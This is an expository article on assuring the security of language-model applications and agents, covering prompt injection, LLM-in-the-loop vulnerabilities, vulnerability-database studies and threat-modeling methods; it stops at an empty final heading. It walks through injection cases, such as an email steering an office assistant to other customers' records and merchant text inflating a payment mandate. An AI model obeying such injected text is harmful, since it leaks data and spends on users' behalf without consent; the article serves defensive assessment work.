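# Security assurance for software whose behavior is generated at run time by language models

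## How these applications run, and what it means to assure them

A language-model application is a program that sends text to a language model and uses the output. The model is a neural network that continues a given text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Some applications only show the continuation to a user. Others act on it by running a command, querying a database or executing newly written code. When the model repeatedly chooses the next action and receives its result, the application is an agent. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance by national cyber security agencies, similarly describes agents as relying on an AI model to interpret a situation and reason about it.

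*System Assurance*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines assurance as justified confidence that a system works as intended and has no exploitable vulnerabilities, intentional or not, at any point in its life. To be justified, an assurance claim must come with stated evidence that somebody else can inspect. For ordinary software, a large part of that evidence is the source code. A language-model application also has source code, but much of what the application does at run time does not appear in that code.

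### One pass through the loop

An imaginary office assistant has three tools, which let it read a company's shared mailbox, query the customer database, and run Python code that the model has written. An employee asks it which customers complained this week and how much each spent last year.

The host code, the ordinary program around the model, first assembles a prompt from a template. The template contains the developer's instructions, a description of each tool and a placeholder, which the host code fills with the employee's question. At the model call, the host code sends the prompt to the model and receives an output. A parser searches that output for a tool call, which is the name of a tool with arguments in an agreed format. Here it finds a request to read this week's mail. The host code fetches forty messages, appends them to the prompt and calls the model again. The second output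 is a database query containing names from those messages, and the third is a short script that adds up the amounts. The parser finds no tool call in the fourth output, so the host code shows the text to the employee and the loop ends.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same loop in a real agent, OpenAI's Codex CLI coding agent, and notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before returning control to the user. Each new Codex prompt begins with the entire previous prompt so that the provider can reuse earlier computation. If the office assistant did the same, a stranger's email would remain in the model's prompt in every later round, including the one in which the model writes the script. When a conversation approaches the limit of the context window, the most text that one model call can handle, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list that includes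 an encrypted record of the model's understanding of the conversation so far. Someone reading the logs could tell that information had carried over but couldn't tell what it was.

### What an assessor can read beforehand

| Part | Before the run | In the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Host code | Fixed and readable | Prompt template, parser, loop |
| Tool code | Fixed; readable if the source is at hand | Mail reader, database client, code runner |
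| Permissions | Fixed and readable | Mailbox access, database account, limits on the code runner |
| Model weights | Fixed, but not readable as rules | A model behind a provider's interface |
| Order of steps | Open | Mail first, or database first |
| Arguments | Open | The wording of each query |
| Generated code | Open | The Python script |
| Retrieved text | Open | Whatever customers wrote this week |
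| Tool list | Sometimes open | Fixed, until the company connects an outside tool server |

Repeated runs do not settle the open rows. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model picks tools and builds their arguments at run time, so the sequence of calls can differ between runs even when the inputs are similar.

The last row depends on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools that other parties supply. Bolin notes that an MCP server can change its list of tools during a conversation. He also notes that the Codex sandbox, which limits the files and network connections a command can access, covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides. Tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. A claim that an agent runs in a sandbox may therefore be true of only some of its tools, so an assessor has to check each one.

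### Prompt injection

Anyone can write to the shared mailbox, so an attacker needs no account on the system. A message might contain a sentence meant for the assistant rather than the staff, asking it to look up another customer's records. If the model complies, the sentence is a prompt injection, which is text from an attacker that the model follows as an instruction. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in a document, a web page or a tool result, as it does here.

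Prompt injection is harder to prevent than SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and a careless program pastes them into its query. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, calls the comparison between the two dangerous. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by keeping the command separate from the values, so the database engine never interprets a value as a command. A language model has no such separation. It processes the developer's instructions, a stranger's email and rows from the database as tokens, and predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can make attacks harder by marking untrusted text or training the model to rank instructions above data, but David C sees a good chance that nothing will ever prevent these attacks completely.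 He prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a term based on an older class of flaw in which a privileged component makes a request on behalf of someone who lacks the privilege.

A trust boundary is a line where data or control passes between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. A designer would want one between the instructions and the mail, but there is nowhere to draw it inside the prompt.

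Injected text does little harm if it only produces a silly answer, but it becomes dangerous when the program acts on the output. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) coined the term LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability for a software flaw that an attacker can exploit only through something the model outputs or decides. The model may write a harmful database query or script, it may choose the wrong tool or give the right tool the wrong arguments, or the program may mishandle the model's output while parsing or displaying it. One of the paper's examples is in the tool-call parser of vLLM, a program for serving models, so parsers also belong on an assessor's list.

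Many flaws in AI software fall outside the definition. One is CVE-2024-11394 (a CVE is a numbered entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities), which affects Transformers, a widely used library for language models. An attacker can craft a model file that runs code while the library loads it, before the model has produced any tokens. Ma and colleagues class this as an ordinary deserialization bug, a kind that security researchers had studied extensively before language models existed.

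### Sources, sinks and counting flaws

A source is a place where untrusted data enters a program, and a sink is a sensitive operation that such data must not control. In the office assistant, the mailbox is a source, and so is any customer database field that customers fill in themselves. The database query and the code runner are sinks, and so is the chat window if it renders links or images from the model's answer. Taint analysis checks whether data from a source can reach a sink.

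The route from outside content to running code may pass through storage. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to fix a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a result, saves it to a file and runs the file. Each step is reasonable for the task, but together they run code from a stranger's web page. An assessor who examined the four tools separately would miss the problem.

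Two numbers describe how well a method finds flaws. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws that the method reports. Suppose the assistant contains ten real flaws. Scanner A prints twelve warnings, and six of them identify six different real flaws. Its precision is 6/12, or 50%, and its recall is 6/10, or 60%. Scanner B warns about all 200 places where outside text could reach a sensitive operation, including the ten flaws. Its recall is 100%, but its precision is only 5%, so its user has to read 190 false alarms. Recall is harder to measure than precision because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real program, so published recall figures depend on lists of known flaws.

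### Verification, testing and monitoring

Verification and testing provide different kinds of evidence for an assurance claim. Verification shows that a stated property holds in every run, for every input, provided that the description of the program it relies on is accurate. Testing runs the program on chosen inputs. Fuzzing is a form of testing that generates many inputs and uses a test oracle, a rule that decides whether a run has failed. A failed test proves that there is a flaw, but passed tests are evidence only about the runs that were tested, and an agent may behave differently when given the same input again.

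A runtime monitor watches the live application and reports or blocks forbidden actions. Its evidence comes from the current run, with the real mail and the real database, which tests don't fully reproduce. It is little help against a harmful plan whose first steps look innocent. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies of specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behavior in agents. They found that monitoring is the most mature way to enforce rules, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a run. The field is still young, and they gave their lowest rating to the evidence for seven of their nine main claims.

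### The argument from Rice's theorem

Some researchers hold that agents cannot be verified, even in principle. They rely on Rice's theorem (1953), under which no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has a given behavior, if some programs have that behavior and others don't.

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) prove in *SoK* that no algorithm can correctly label every agent safe or unsafe before it runs. Suppose one could. For any program M and input w, we could build an agent whose instructions are to simulate M on w and perform a forbidden deletion if M finishes. This agent is unsafe exactly when M finishes, so its label would show whether M finishes. The algorithm would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved in 1936 to be impossible.

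Shi and colleagues conclude from this that permissions granted in advance cannot govern an agent. They give the example of an agent with permission to read mail, which may summarize meeting notes or extract password-reset links, depending on the text it reads. The example is fair, but the point doesn't require a theorem, because anyone can see before the run that permission to read all mail covers both uses.

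Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, locate the obstacle in the agent's tools rather than in the model. Their tiny example agent asks a computer to run a harmless program on its input and, if that program ever returns, asks it to run a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent will make the second request requires predicting whether the first program halts. A list of approved tools does not help if it includes an interpreter, because the agent can then pass the dangerous program to that interpreter as data. The office assistant's code runner is such an interpreter.

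Neither proof needs a language model, since a ten-line script could be the agent in both. Franco and Gershenson locate the impossibility in the programs, not necessarily in the agent. Rice's theorem covers the traditional software, with its deterministic code paths, that Shi and colleagues contrast with agents. That software includes payroll systems and web browsers, which people have assessed for decades. The theorem also concerns methods that must work for every program, whereas an assessor has to judge only one. Franco and Gershenson grant that the safety of a single agent is a single proposition, which somebody might prove, but they show that any certification method fixed in advance will miss some safe agents.

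Real computers are finite, but that does not make safety much easier to check in practice. Franco and Gershenson show that safety becomes decidable if the context, the values in it and the running time of tools are all limited, and an algorithm can recognize the dangerous programs. One can then simulate the agent until it stops or repeats an earlier state. But if the context has room for L entries and the largest value is B, the simulation may need up to (B + 3)^L rounds, which is ten billion for ten entries with values up to 7. The problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and having the agent's full description does not remove the difficulty.

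Over-approximation makes it possible to prove that ordinary software is safe. An analysis considers a larger set of behaviors that certainly includes the program's real ones. For instance, it assumes that both branches of a condition can occur. If nothing in the larger set breaks the rule, the program is safe. Otherwise, the analysis raises an alarm, which may be false. The verifier for eBPF, a system for loading small programs into the core of an operating system, works similarly. It admits the programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some safe ones. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) uses it as an example of what remains possible under the theorem. A verifier doesn't need to classify every program, as long as it has a checkable set that contains every program it must admit and none that it must reject.

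Pérez-Acle also shows that the limit depends on the kind of rule being checked. For a rule of the form "never do this", running a program long enough exposes any violation, but no checkable set of rules can certify every safe program. For confidentiality, where published output must not depend on a secret, no general procedure can confirm that a program leaks or that it doesn't. To measure how often the limit on "never do this" rules matters in practice, he generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. An eight-step test missed none of the shortest unsafe programs but 30.2% of the longest. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. He concludes that the difficulty comes from adversarial programs, not typical ones.

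The percentages come from random programs for a toy machine, so they do not transfer to an office assistant, but the distinction does. In the proofs the adversary writes the program, whereas the assistant's attacker writes only mail, and the host code comes from a developer who wants it to be analyzable. The generated script is the exception. If an injected message can steer what the model writes, the attacker helps write that script, so the worst case deserves attention there.

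### What no code describes

The model call is the new element in these applications, because nobody can read from the model's weights a rule such as "the customer name in the query comes from the employee's question and never from a mail". This is not a problem of computability, since, as Franco and Gershenson observe, the weights are fixed and one pass through a model with fixed numerical precision is a bounded calculation. For an ordinary library function, an analyst finds that kind of rule in the source code. If the source is missing, the analyst can use a data-flow summary, which states which inputs of a call influence its output. For a model call, the only summary that is safe to assume is that everything in the prompt may influence everything in the output.

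With that summary in place, taint analysis of the office assistant reports that every customer's mail can reach the database and the code runner. The report is correct, but it would be the same for a model that resists nearly all injected instructions as for one that follows all of them. This is the same situation as Scanner B. A narrower summary would have to assume something about the model that the code doesn't guarantee.

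Over-approximation still works wherever the surrounding program confines the model's output. Consider, for example, the claim that an assistant never changes a customer record through its query tool. If the assistant's database account has only read rights, the claim follows from the permissions and the database's access checks, whatever text the model produces, and an assessor can verify it. If the account can write and only the prompt forbids writing, the claim is a prediction about the model's behavior. Testers can report how often the model broke the rule on the messages they tried, but examining the host code can't turn that rate into a guarantee about future messages.

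## What the public record of vulnerabilities shows

An assessor with limited time needs to know which parts of an application like the office assistant have failed in real software. Public vulnerability databases record some of these failures, but most of their entries about AI software describe ordinary bugs. No field marks the entries that involved a model's behavior, so someone has to read the entries to find them.

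### Forty-one flaws that needed a model

Ma and colleagues did that reading to build a dataset called LiLCVE. They began with the 230 open-source components listed as targets on Huntr, a platform that pays researchers for finding flaws in AI software. They searched three public databases for flaws in those components, matching only the field that names the affected product, to exclude entries that mentioned a component only in the description. After merging duplicates, they had 2,888 entries from 2023 to 2025.

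Five security researchers, each with more than three years of experience, labeled every entry independently. They identified where the attacker's input entered, traced its path to the sensitive operation, and asked whether that path needed a model. They settled disagreements by discussion.

Only 116 entries had anything to do with language models, and in 75 of those an attacker could manage without any model output. That leaves 41 LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities, or 1.4% of the entries. The researchers kept doubtful cases out of this group, so the true number for these components may be somewhat higher. Ma and colleagues sort the 41 into five categories:

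| Category | Cases | What goes wrong | Where to look in the office assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code | 20 | The program runs code or a formula that the model wrote. | The code runner |
| Generated queries | 7 | The program sends the database a query that the model wrote, without limiting what the query can do. | The database client |
| Tool actions | 7 | An attacker influences which privileged tool the model picks, or the arguments it supplies. | Every tool, and the permissions behind it |
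| Rendered output | 4 | The interface displays the model's answer as a web page or formatted text, including any active content. | The chat window |
| Parsed output | 3 | The code that interprets the model's output mishandles it. | The tool-call parser |

In 34 of the 41 cases, the program carries out something the model wrote or chose. This helps an assessor, because the places where a program does so are often visible in the host code. Many of the generated-code flaws end in a call to a Python function such as exec or eval, which an assessor can search for. Displaying the model's answer can also be unsafe, but this is easier to overlook because it hardly seems like an action. In ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat interface, the page displayed HTML from the model with the usual filtering switched off.

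The database labels do not help find such cases. Most entries carry a code from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of software flaw types. Four old types of injection flaw account for 27 of the 41, and their codes also apply when an attacker types the harmful text directly into a web form.

Of the 41 flaws, 21 (51.2%) are rated critical. Changing one rating would move that share by 2.4 points. Even if the 41 were a random sample of all such flaws, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 66%, and they are not a random sample, because bounty hunters go after flaws that pay. Half of the cases also involve running generated code, and code execution gets some of the highest severity scores. Ma and colleagues find a larger share of critical ratings here than among ordinary flaws, but the paper's abstract and body give different sizes for the gap, so only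 its direction is usable.

### Why the percentages disagree

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, examined 529 vulnerabilities in 77 open-source projects and classed 98 of them (18.5%) as specific to language models. That share is thirteen times the one in LiLCVE.

Most of the difference comes from the definition. Wang and colleagues count a flaw as specific to language models if it arises from something typical of such systems, including model files, prompt templates and datasets. Of the 98 flaws they count, 54 concern the handling of these resources. The largest group, with 28 flaws, involves loading model files unsafely, as in the Transformers bug, which falls outside Ma and colleagues' definition. Another seven involve prompt templates that can run code when the program fills them in, before the model receives anything.

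Only 24 of the 529 flaws (4.5%) are exploited through the model's output. The corresponding figure for LiLCVE is 1.4%. The remaining gap probably reflects the choice of projects, because Wang and colleagues selected software for building and running language models, whereas Huntr's list also includes general machine-learning and computing frameworks. Generated code is the most common category in both studies and generated queries the second most common, with 11 and 5 of Wang and colleagues' 24 cases. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because 348 of the 529 vulnerabilities also came from Huntr.

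A survey that counts the flaws in every library an application depends on finds very few that need a model. Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, collected 3,859 applications from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and programs that use them. They listed the libraries each application needs, then the libraries those libraries need, and looked up the known flaws in all of them. This produced 1,229 entries, the oldest from 2008. The LiLCVE researchers went through the same entries and found that only 11, or 0.9%, needed a model.

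A company needs the long list to check whether its assistant contains outdated libraries, but someone deciding how to examine the code around a model call would learn little from 99% of it.

For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026), Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues searched a year of GitHub's security advisories, up to January 2026, for keywords such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain". They found 295 advisories, but 35 of these affected packages with little or no connection to language models. They drew 100 at random from the other 260 and labeled them by hand, using a list of ten risks from OWASP, a foundation for software security. An advisory could receive several labels.

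The most common label was supply chain, which covers risks from compromised or vulnerable models, data, tools and libraries. It appeared on 44 advisories. Excessive agency, meaning that the model has more permissions or freedom than is safe, appeared on 20, prompt injection on 18, and unsafe handling of the model's output on 12. These last three labels are the closest to Ma and colleagues' definition. Of the 100 advisories, 29 carry at least one of the three, and seven carry all three, the combination that would do the most harm in the office assistant.

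Shifat and colleagues found no new kind of coding error behind these labels. Code injection, command injection and unsafe deserialization lead the list, as they might for any web software. They also note that the advisory format has no field for whether a model was involved. Each research team therefore has to decide this by hand, using its own rule, so their percentages can't be expected to match.

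### One busy project

The record also depends on where people look for vulnerabilities. OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that connects a language model to messaging services and to the user's own computer. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) counted 470 advisories against it in the eleven weeks from the end of January 2026, more than Shifat and colleagues found for all language-model software in a year. The first 73 came from a single coordinated audit.

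Counts of OpenClaw's vulnerabilities vary by source. *ASTELD* (2026), which classifies autonomous agents, reports that public trackers listed more than 100 advisories but only about ten CVEs within five months of the project suddenly becoming popular, and that security vendors using different counting rules published larger totals. A study that collected only CVEs would miss most of this record.

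Of the 470 advisories, 11 (2.3%) concern the context window. This count leaves out flaws in other components that the model can help trigger, because Suwansathit and colleagues sort each flaw by the component in which the vulnerable operation happens. For example, if an injected instruction leads to a command that OpenClaw's filter should have stopped, they count the flaw under the filter, which has 77 advisories.

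More than half of the advisories concern two ordinary parts of the program. The gateway that connects its components accounts for 121, and the adapters for messaging services account for 119. The adapters had a recurring fault that a reviewer could find without knowing anything about language models. They recognized trusted senders by identity details that can change on the messaging service.

Known but unpatched flaws are just as mundane, and very common. Wang and colleagues checked 63,243 language-model services reachable from the internet and found that 45.6% had at least one published flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely. Three popular projects accounted for over 90% of the vulnerable services. On these figures, comparing version numbers with published advisories would reveal a problem in nearly half of such services without anyone examining a model call.

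### Where the research has gone

An assessor might look to academic papers to fill gaps in the databases. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) screened 743 records and reviewed the 85 papers on agent security from 2023 to 2025 that met its criteria. It divided an agent into four layers and counted the papers on each. A paper could count more than once.

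The input layer, where prompt injection occurs, appears in 56 papers (66%). Reasoning and planning appear in 35, and communication with other agents, memory and the outside world appears in 24. The action layer, where the agent calls tools and runs code, appears in only four (4.7%), but most flaws in LiLCVE involve these actions.

Hossain and colleagues say the imbalance reflects what is convenient to study rather than real risk. Anyone with access to a model can test prompts on it, whereas testing an attack on tools requires a working agent and a system it can damage. The explanation is plausible, but the 4.7% probably overstates the neglect. The review assigns an attack to the layer where it starts, so an injected email that ends in a harmful tool call can count as an input problem. Its table of attack types cites nine works under the action layer. One reviewer classified most of the papers,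 and a second checked 15 of them.

Even with nine papers instead of four, the literature has little on what the surrounding program does once the model has been manipulated, which is the question that matters most to an assessor. Papers about attacks outnumber papers about defenses by 3.9 to 1. Reading them would prepare someone well to attack the office assistant's prompt but rather poorly to assess its code runner.

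### What never gets an entry

The studies of CVEs and advisories all rely on open-source software, where outsiders can read the code and publish what they find. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that flaws may be missing because a product is proprietary, an agreement requires confidentiality, or a vendor reported too little. Some of the most widely used agents come from companies that decide what to disclose, though researchers occasionally publish flaws anyway. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes one method, discovered by the security engineer Aonan Guan, that worked against coding tools from several companies.

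Many AI vendors have no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They found no public reporting channel at 36% of them, and only 18% mentioned AI issues. Fourteen policies named prompt injection; ten accepted reports about it and four excluded them.

Vendors' reasons for rejecting reports about AI help explain what is missing from the public record. Eight said such reports show too little impact, and seven said the model is behaving as expected. Five said the results can't be reproduced, but prompt injection is hard to reproduce when an agent's runs vary. Two said they had no way to patch the problem. One policy accepts a report only if the model's output changes a victim's account or data, a condition close to the definition of an LLM-in-the-loop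 vulnerability.

OpenClaw makes a similar distinction in its security policy. It lists prompt injection without a "boundary bypass" among common false positives, and usually closes such reports without changing any code. According to VPN Central's *OpenClaw prompt injection risks can turn AI agents into data exfiltration tools*, the project still tells operators to assume that injected text can manipulate the agent, and promises protection only at boundaries such as authentication, the sandbox and command approval.

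This policy is reasonable, since developers can fix a sandbox but can't fix a model's tendency to follow malicious instructions. However, it leaves some failures out of the public record. Suppose a stranger's email causes the office assistant to look up another customer's spending and include it in an answer. The assistant has permission to read the database, so the email hasn't bypassed a security boundary. A project with a policy like OpenClaw's wouldn't publish an advisory, even though the assistant had improperly disclosed a customer's data.

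User complaints contain some information that the databases lack. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) collects 180 GitHub issues and 162 Reddit posts about OpenClaw's security. Access control, exposed data, injection and unsafe execution are the main concerns here too. Many of the Reddit posts concern how people had set up the agent, which an advisory about the code would not cover. In a scenario the researchers reconstructed from one post, a user asks the agent to debug a project, and the agent reads a configuration file and repeats the passwords in it, even though there is no attacker and every component works as intended. Akhond and colleagues treat all of this material as reports of concerns and did not check whether an attacker could exploit them.

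The assessor would find no entries for the office assistant itself, since companies rarely publish advisories about software they built for their own use. The assessor would find entries for its libraries, but would have to work out from the assistant's design where a stranger's email could do harm.

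## Threat modeling

Threat modeling is the usual way to work out from a system's design where an attacker could do harm. It can start before anyone has written code. The security firm Trail of Bits (2025), which publishes its own procedure, TRAIL, considers the design phase an ideal time because no users rely on the features yet and changes are still easy. The method also works on finished systems. In 2022 the firm assessed Linkerd, which manages network traffic inside clusters of servers, and found a web dashboard without access controls. An attacker who discovered its address could have studied the whole cluster.

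Most versions of threat modeling follow similar steps. The analyst lists the assets and the attackers, draws the data flows, marks the trust boundaries, asks what can go wrong at each boundary, ranks these threats and turns them into tests. A call to a language model makes several of these steps harder.

### Assets, attackers and data flows

The office assistant's assets include the customer records, the mail, the server that runs the scripts, and the accuracy of the answers. Possible attackers include anyone who can send an email and any customer who can fill in a database field. Employees are also possible attackers, because the assistant's database account may be able to read records that a particular employee is not allowed to see.

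A data flow diagram has four kinds of element: external entities such as people and outside systems, processes, data stores, and the flows between them. In ordinary software, the code fixes most of the flows. In the office assistant's example run, data moved from the mailbox to the database to the code runner, but the model chose that order and the host code does not enforce it. The diagram therefore has to show every flow that the permissions allow. The result of each of the three tools can influence a later call to any of them, including the same one, so there are nine possible flows between tools. The example run shows two of them.

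All nine pass through the prompt, so a sentence from the first email can influence every later action in the session. Text in the database can take effect much later, because a customer could fill in a field months before an employee asks a question that retrieves it.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's scheme for letting shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. Digital signatures protect the order once someone has signed it, but catalog text and tool results influence the order before that. In one of the paper's attack scenarios, a user wants a camera for at most $50, and a merchant's text leads the agent to request authority to spend $80. The user approves the request, and every signature is valid. An analyst whose diagram starts at the signature would miss this attack.

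### Following trust across the boundaries

Trail of Bits places a trust boundary wherever a security control governs, or should govern, a connection between components. It groups components that share boundaries into trust zones, then pairs each connection with the attackers who could use it. No boundary can exist within the assistant's prompt, so the important ones lie between the model's output and the tools, where the host code or the database can still reject a request.

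How strict those controls need to be depends on how far anyone can trust the output. In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference on the approach of the consultancy NCC Group, Brauchler says a model should be trusted exactly as much as the least trusted input it receives. An assessor can apply this rule to each round of the assistant's work. At the first model call, the prompt contains only the developer's instructions and the employee's question, so the output should be trusted as much as the employee. Once the mail has arrived, the output should be trusted only as much as a stranger, in that round and every remaining one. A second model that checks the first doesn't restore the trust if it reads the same text.

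Brauchler records the results in a matrix of sources and sinks. For the office assistant it might look like this:

| Sink | Employee's question | Customer's email | Field filled in by a customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database client | The employee sees records that their own account would not show. | A stranger triggers a search for other customers' records. | The same, once a query returns the field |
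| Code runner | The employee runs code on the company's server. | A stranger influences the script. | The same, once a query returns the field |
| Chat window | Little harm, since employees see their own text | The answer misleads the employee or contains a harmful link. | The same, once a query returns the field |

He also suggests replacing every model in the design with an attacker and asking what that attacker could do. For more precision, the exercise can replace only the models that receive untrusted data. An attacker in place of the assistant's model could read whatever the database account can read and run any script that the code runner permits. This exercise gives an upper limit on the damage without relying on estimates of how often prompt injection succeeds, which go out of date with each new model or attack.

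However, the rule is too strict to help with ranking. Brauchler concludes that a model exposed to untrusted data should have no access to sensitive resources. The office assistant breaks this rule by design, since its job is to read strangers' mail and look up customer records. The company can change the design, for example by giving the mail to a separate model with no tools, or it can keep the design and accept the risk. If it accepts the risk, it should say so in the assessment.

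### Asking what can go wrong

STRIDE is the most common checklist for this step. According to Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026), Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed it at Microsoft in the 1990s. The name comes from the initials of six types of threat:

| Type | Meaning | Example in the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as somebody else | A stranger's email appears to come from a manager. |
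| Tampering | Changing data without permission | An injected instruction alters a customer record, if the database account can write. |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can then prove | The log shows a query but not whose text led to it. |
| Information disclosure | Revealing data to the wrong person | An answer includes another customer's spending. |
| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable | Many very long emails use up the model budget. |
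| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights that one should not have | Someone without an account gets a script to run on the server. |

The six types describe the consequences of prompt injection quite well. They are less useful for identifying the cause, because they don't help an analyst notice that reading an email can lead to a database query. Bishop Fox, a security consultancy, attributes this gap to the assumption that each part of a system has one fixed role. An agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once.

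The consultancy illustrates this with a flight-booking agent. If the agent only looks up internal records for an employee, it faces nearly the same threats as an ordinary program, and STRIDE is enough. If it can also contact airlines and consult company approvals, a vendor's reply may contain an instruction to skip the approval step.

Several groups have extended the checklist for such cases. *ASTRIDE* (2025) makes the simplest extension, adding a seventh category for attacks specific to agents. Huang's *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (2025) introduced MAESTRO, which instead divides the system into seven layers, each with its own list of threats: the model, its data, the agent framework, the infrastructure, monitoring, security and compliance, and the surrounding market of users and other agents. This directs attention to parts that a diagram of the main program may leave out. For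 instance, the monitoring layer includes the risk that logs expose sensitive data, such as the customers' mail that the office assistant's logs would contain. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, released the ten-layer *MAESTRO v2* (2026) for open review in June.

Analysts can identify a threat more reliably than they can assign it to a layer. Bishop Fox's example puts an agent with excessive permissions in layer 6 in one place and layer 4 in another. This inconsistency does no harm if the team fixes the permissions, but it makes counts of threats per layer fairly meaningless.

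OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) lists 17 threats, with questions for identifying the relevant ones, and deliberately does not prescribe a method. The first question is whether the agent decides its own steps. The office assistant does, so the analyst considers whether someone could redirect its goal and whether anyone could reconstruct its decisions afterwards. The next question concerns stored memory, where an attacker could plant false information for later use. An analyst using STRIDE alone could easily miss two other threats on the list: attacks through model-generated code, and attacks that overwhelm human reviewers with too many or overly complex requests.

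*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) rates the coverage in OWASP's agentic guidance as strong for poisoned memory and the tool supply chain, but only moderate for data leakage and behavior that varies between runs. Data leakage is probably the largest risk for the office assistant.

### How much the checklists find

Three studies from 2026 compared methods on the same system. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied three methods designed for AI systems to a real business system and compared the results with OWASP's list of ten risks for language-model applications. The system, which is much like the office assistant, reads customers' emails and attachments and produces market reports for them.

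Two of the three methods identified prompt injection at all four steps the researchers examined. The third, which combines STRIDE with older attacks on machine learning, missed it. None of the three raised excessive agency, unsafe handling of the model's output, or supply-chain risks. The first two omissions are serious because most of the flaws in LiLCVE fall into those categories. The study covers only one system, though, and the researchers themselves decided which threats matched which OWASP risks.

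Seven members of the development team then read the results. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team would not have noticed the possible data leakage through cloud services. Even an incomplete method can be worth the effort if the developers haven't thought about these threats before.

*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) tests threat modeling tools against a list of 63 flaws that developers had deliberately built into a practice banking application. Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which draws on a fixed library of STRIDE threats, covered 35 of them (55.6%) and missed all ten in the AI customer-support feature. The researchers' own tool, ThreMoLIA, uses a language model and several threat catalogues. It covered 46 flaws when given only the data flow diagram. Combining two configurations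 that also received project documentation raised the total to 58 (92.1%), including all ten AI flaws.

These percentages are a form of recall. The study did not measure precision, so a tool as indiscriminate as Scanner B would get a perfect score. The model may also have seen the public banking application during training, although Adamov and colleagues renamed it to reduce that risk.

The Microsoft tool probably did poorly on AI flaws more because of its library than because of the six STRIDE categories. Aviv and colleagues used MAESTRO to catalogue 48 threats to the payments protocol, then ran STRIDE-GPT, a tool in which a language model generates STRIDE threats from a description. It found 32 of the 48 at least in part, including six of the ten in which an attacker manipulates the meaning of the purchase. The comparison favors MAESTRO because the researchers scored STRIDE-GPT against the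 MAESTRO catalogue, but STRIDE-GPT found nothing that the catalogue lacked. The researchers ran STRIDE-GPT only once for each of five deployment designs, so the study doesn't show how much its output varies.

### Ranking the threats

The usual severity score for software flaws is CVSS, which runs from 0 to 10. Aviv and colleagues ranked their threats with AIVSS, which averages the CVSS score with a second score for agent-specific factors. There are ten such factors, including autonomy, tool use and memory, and each counts 0, 0.5 or 1. For attacks that researchers have demonstrated but not seen in real use, and with no allowance for defenses, the formula is

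AIVSS = (CVSS + agent factors) / 2 × 0.97

Poisoning the agent's context before the user signs has a CVSS score of 8.3 and an agent score of 6.5, which gives a combined score of 7.2 (high). Reusing an old payment authorization in a single-agent system has a higher CVSS score, 8.9, but its agent score is only 4.0, so its combined score is 6.3 (medium).

An ordinary flaw with the maximum CVSS score and no agent factors gets an AIVSS score of 4.9 by the same arithmetic. Ranking all of an application's flaws this way would push the ordinary ones down the list, and those make up most of OpenClaw's advisories. It is safer to rank ordinary flaws by CVSS alone and use AIVSS only to compare agent-specific threats with one another.

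Eight experts applied the scheme consistently to a sample of the threats, with 111 of their 120 ratings falling in the same severity band as the original rating. However, they received a finished list of threats and a fixed architecture for each, so the study doesn't test whether independent analysts would produce the same list.

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers et al., 2026) starts with the assets. The analyst first estimates how bad the loss of each asset would be, then judges how likely the loss is by drawing an attack tree, with the harm at the root and the ways to cause it as branches. The paper applies this method to a personal agent built on OpenClaw and shows that network restrictions and minimal permissions reduce risk by limiting what a successful injection can reach. For the office assistant, the method would rank leaked customer records and hostile code on the server highest, because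 the damage is large and an email may be enough to cause it. A slowdown caused by a flood of long emails would rank well below these.

### From threats to tests: the Comet audit

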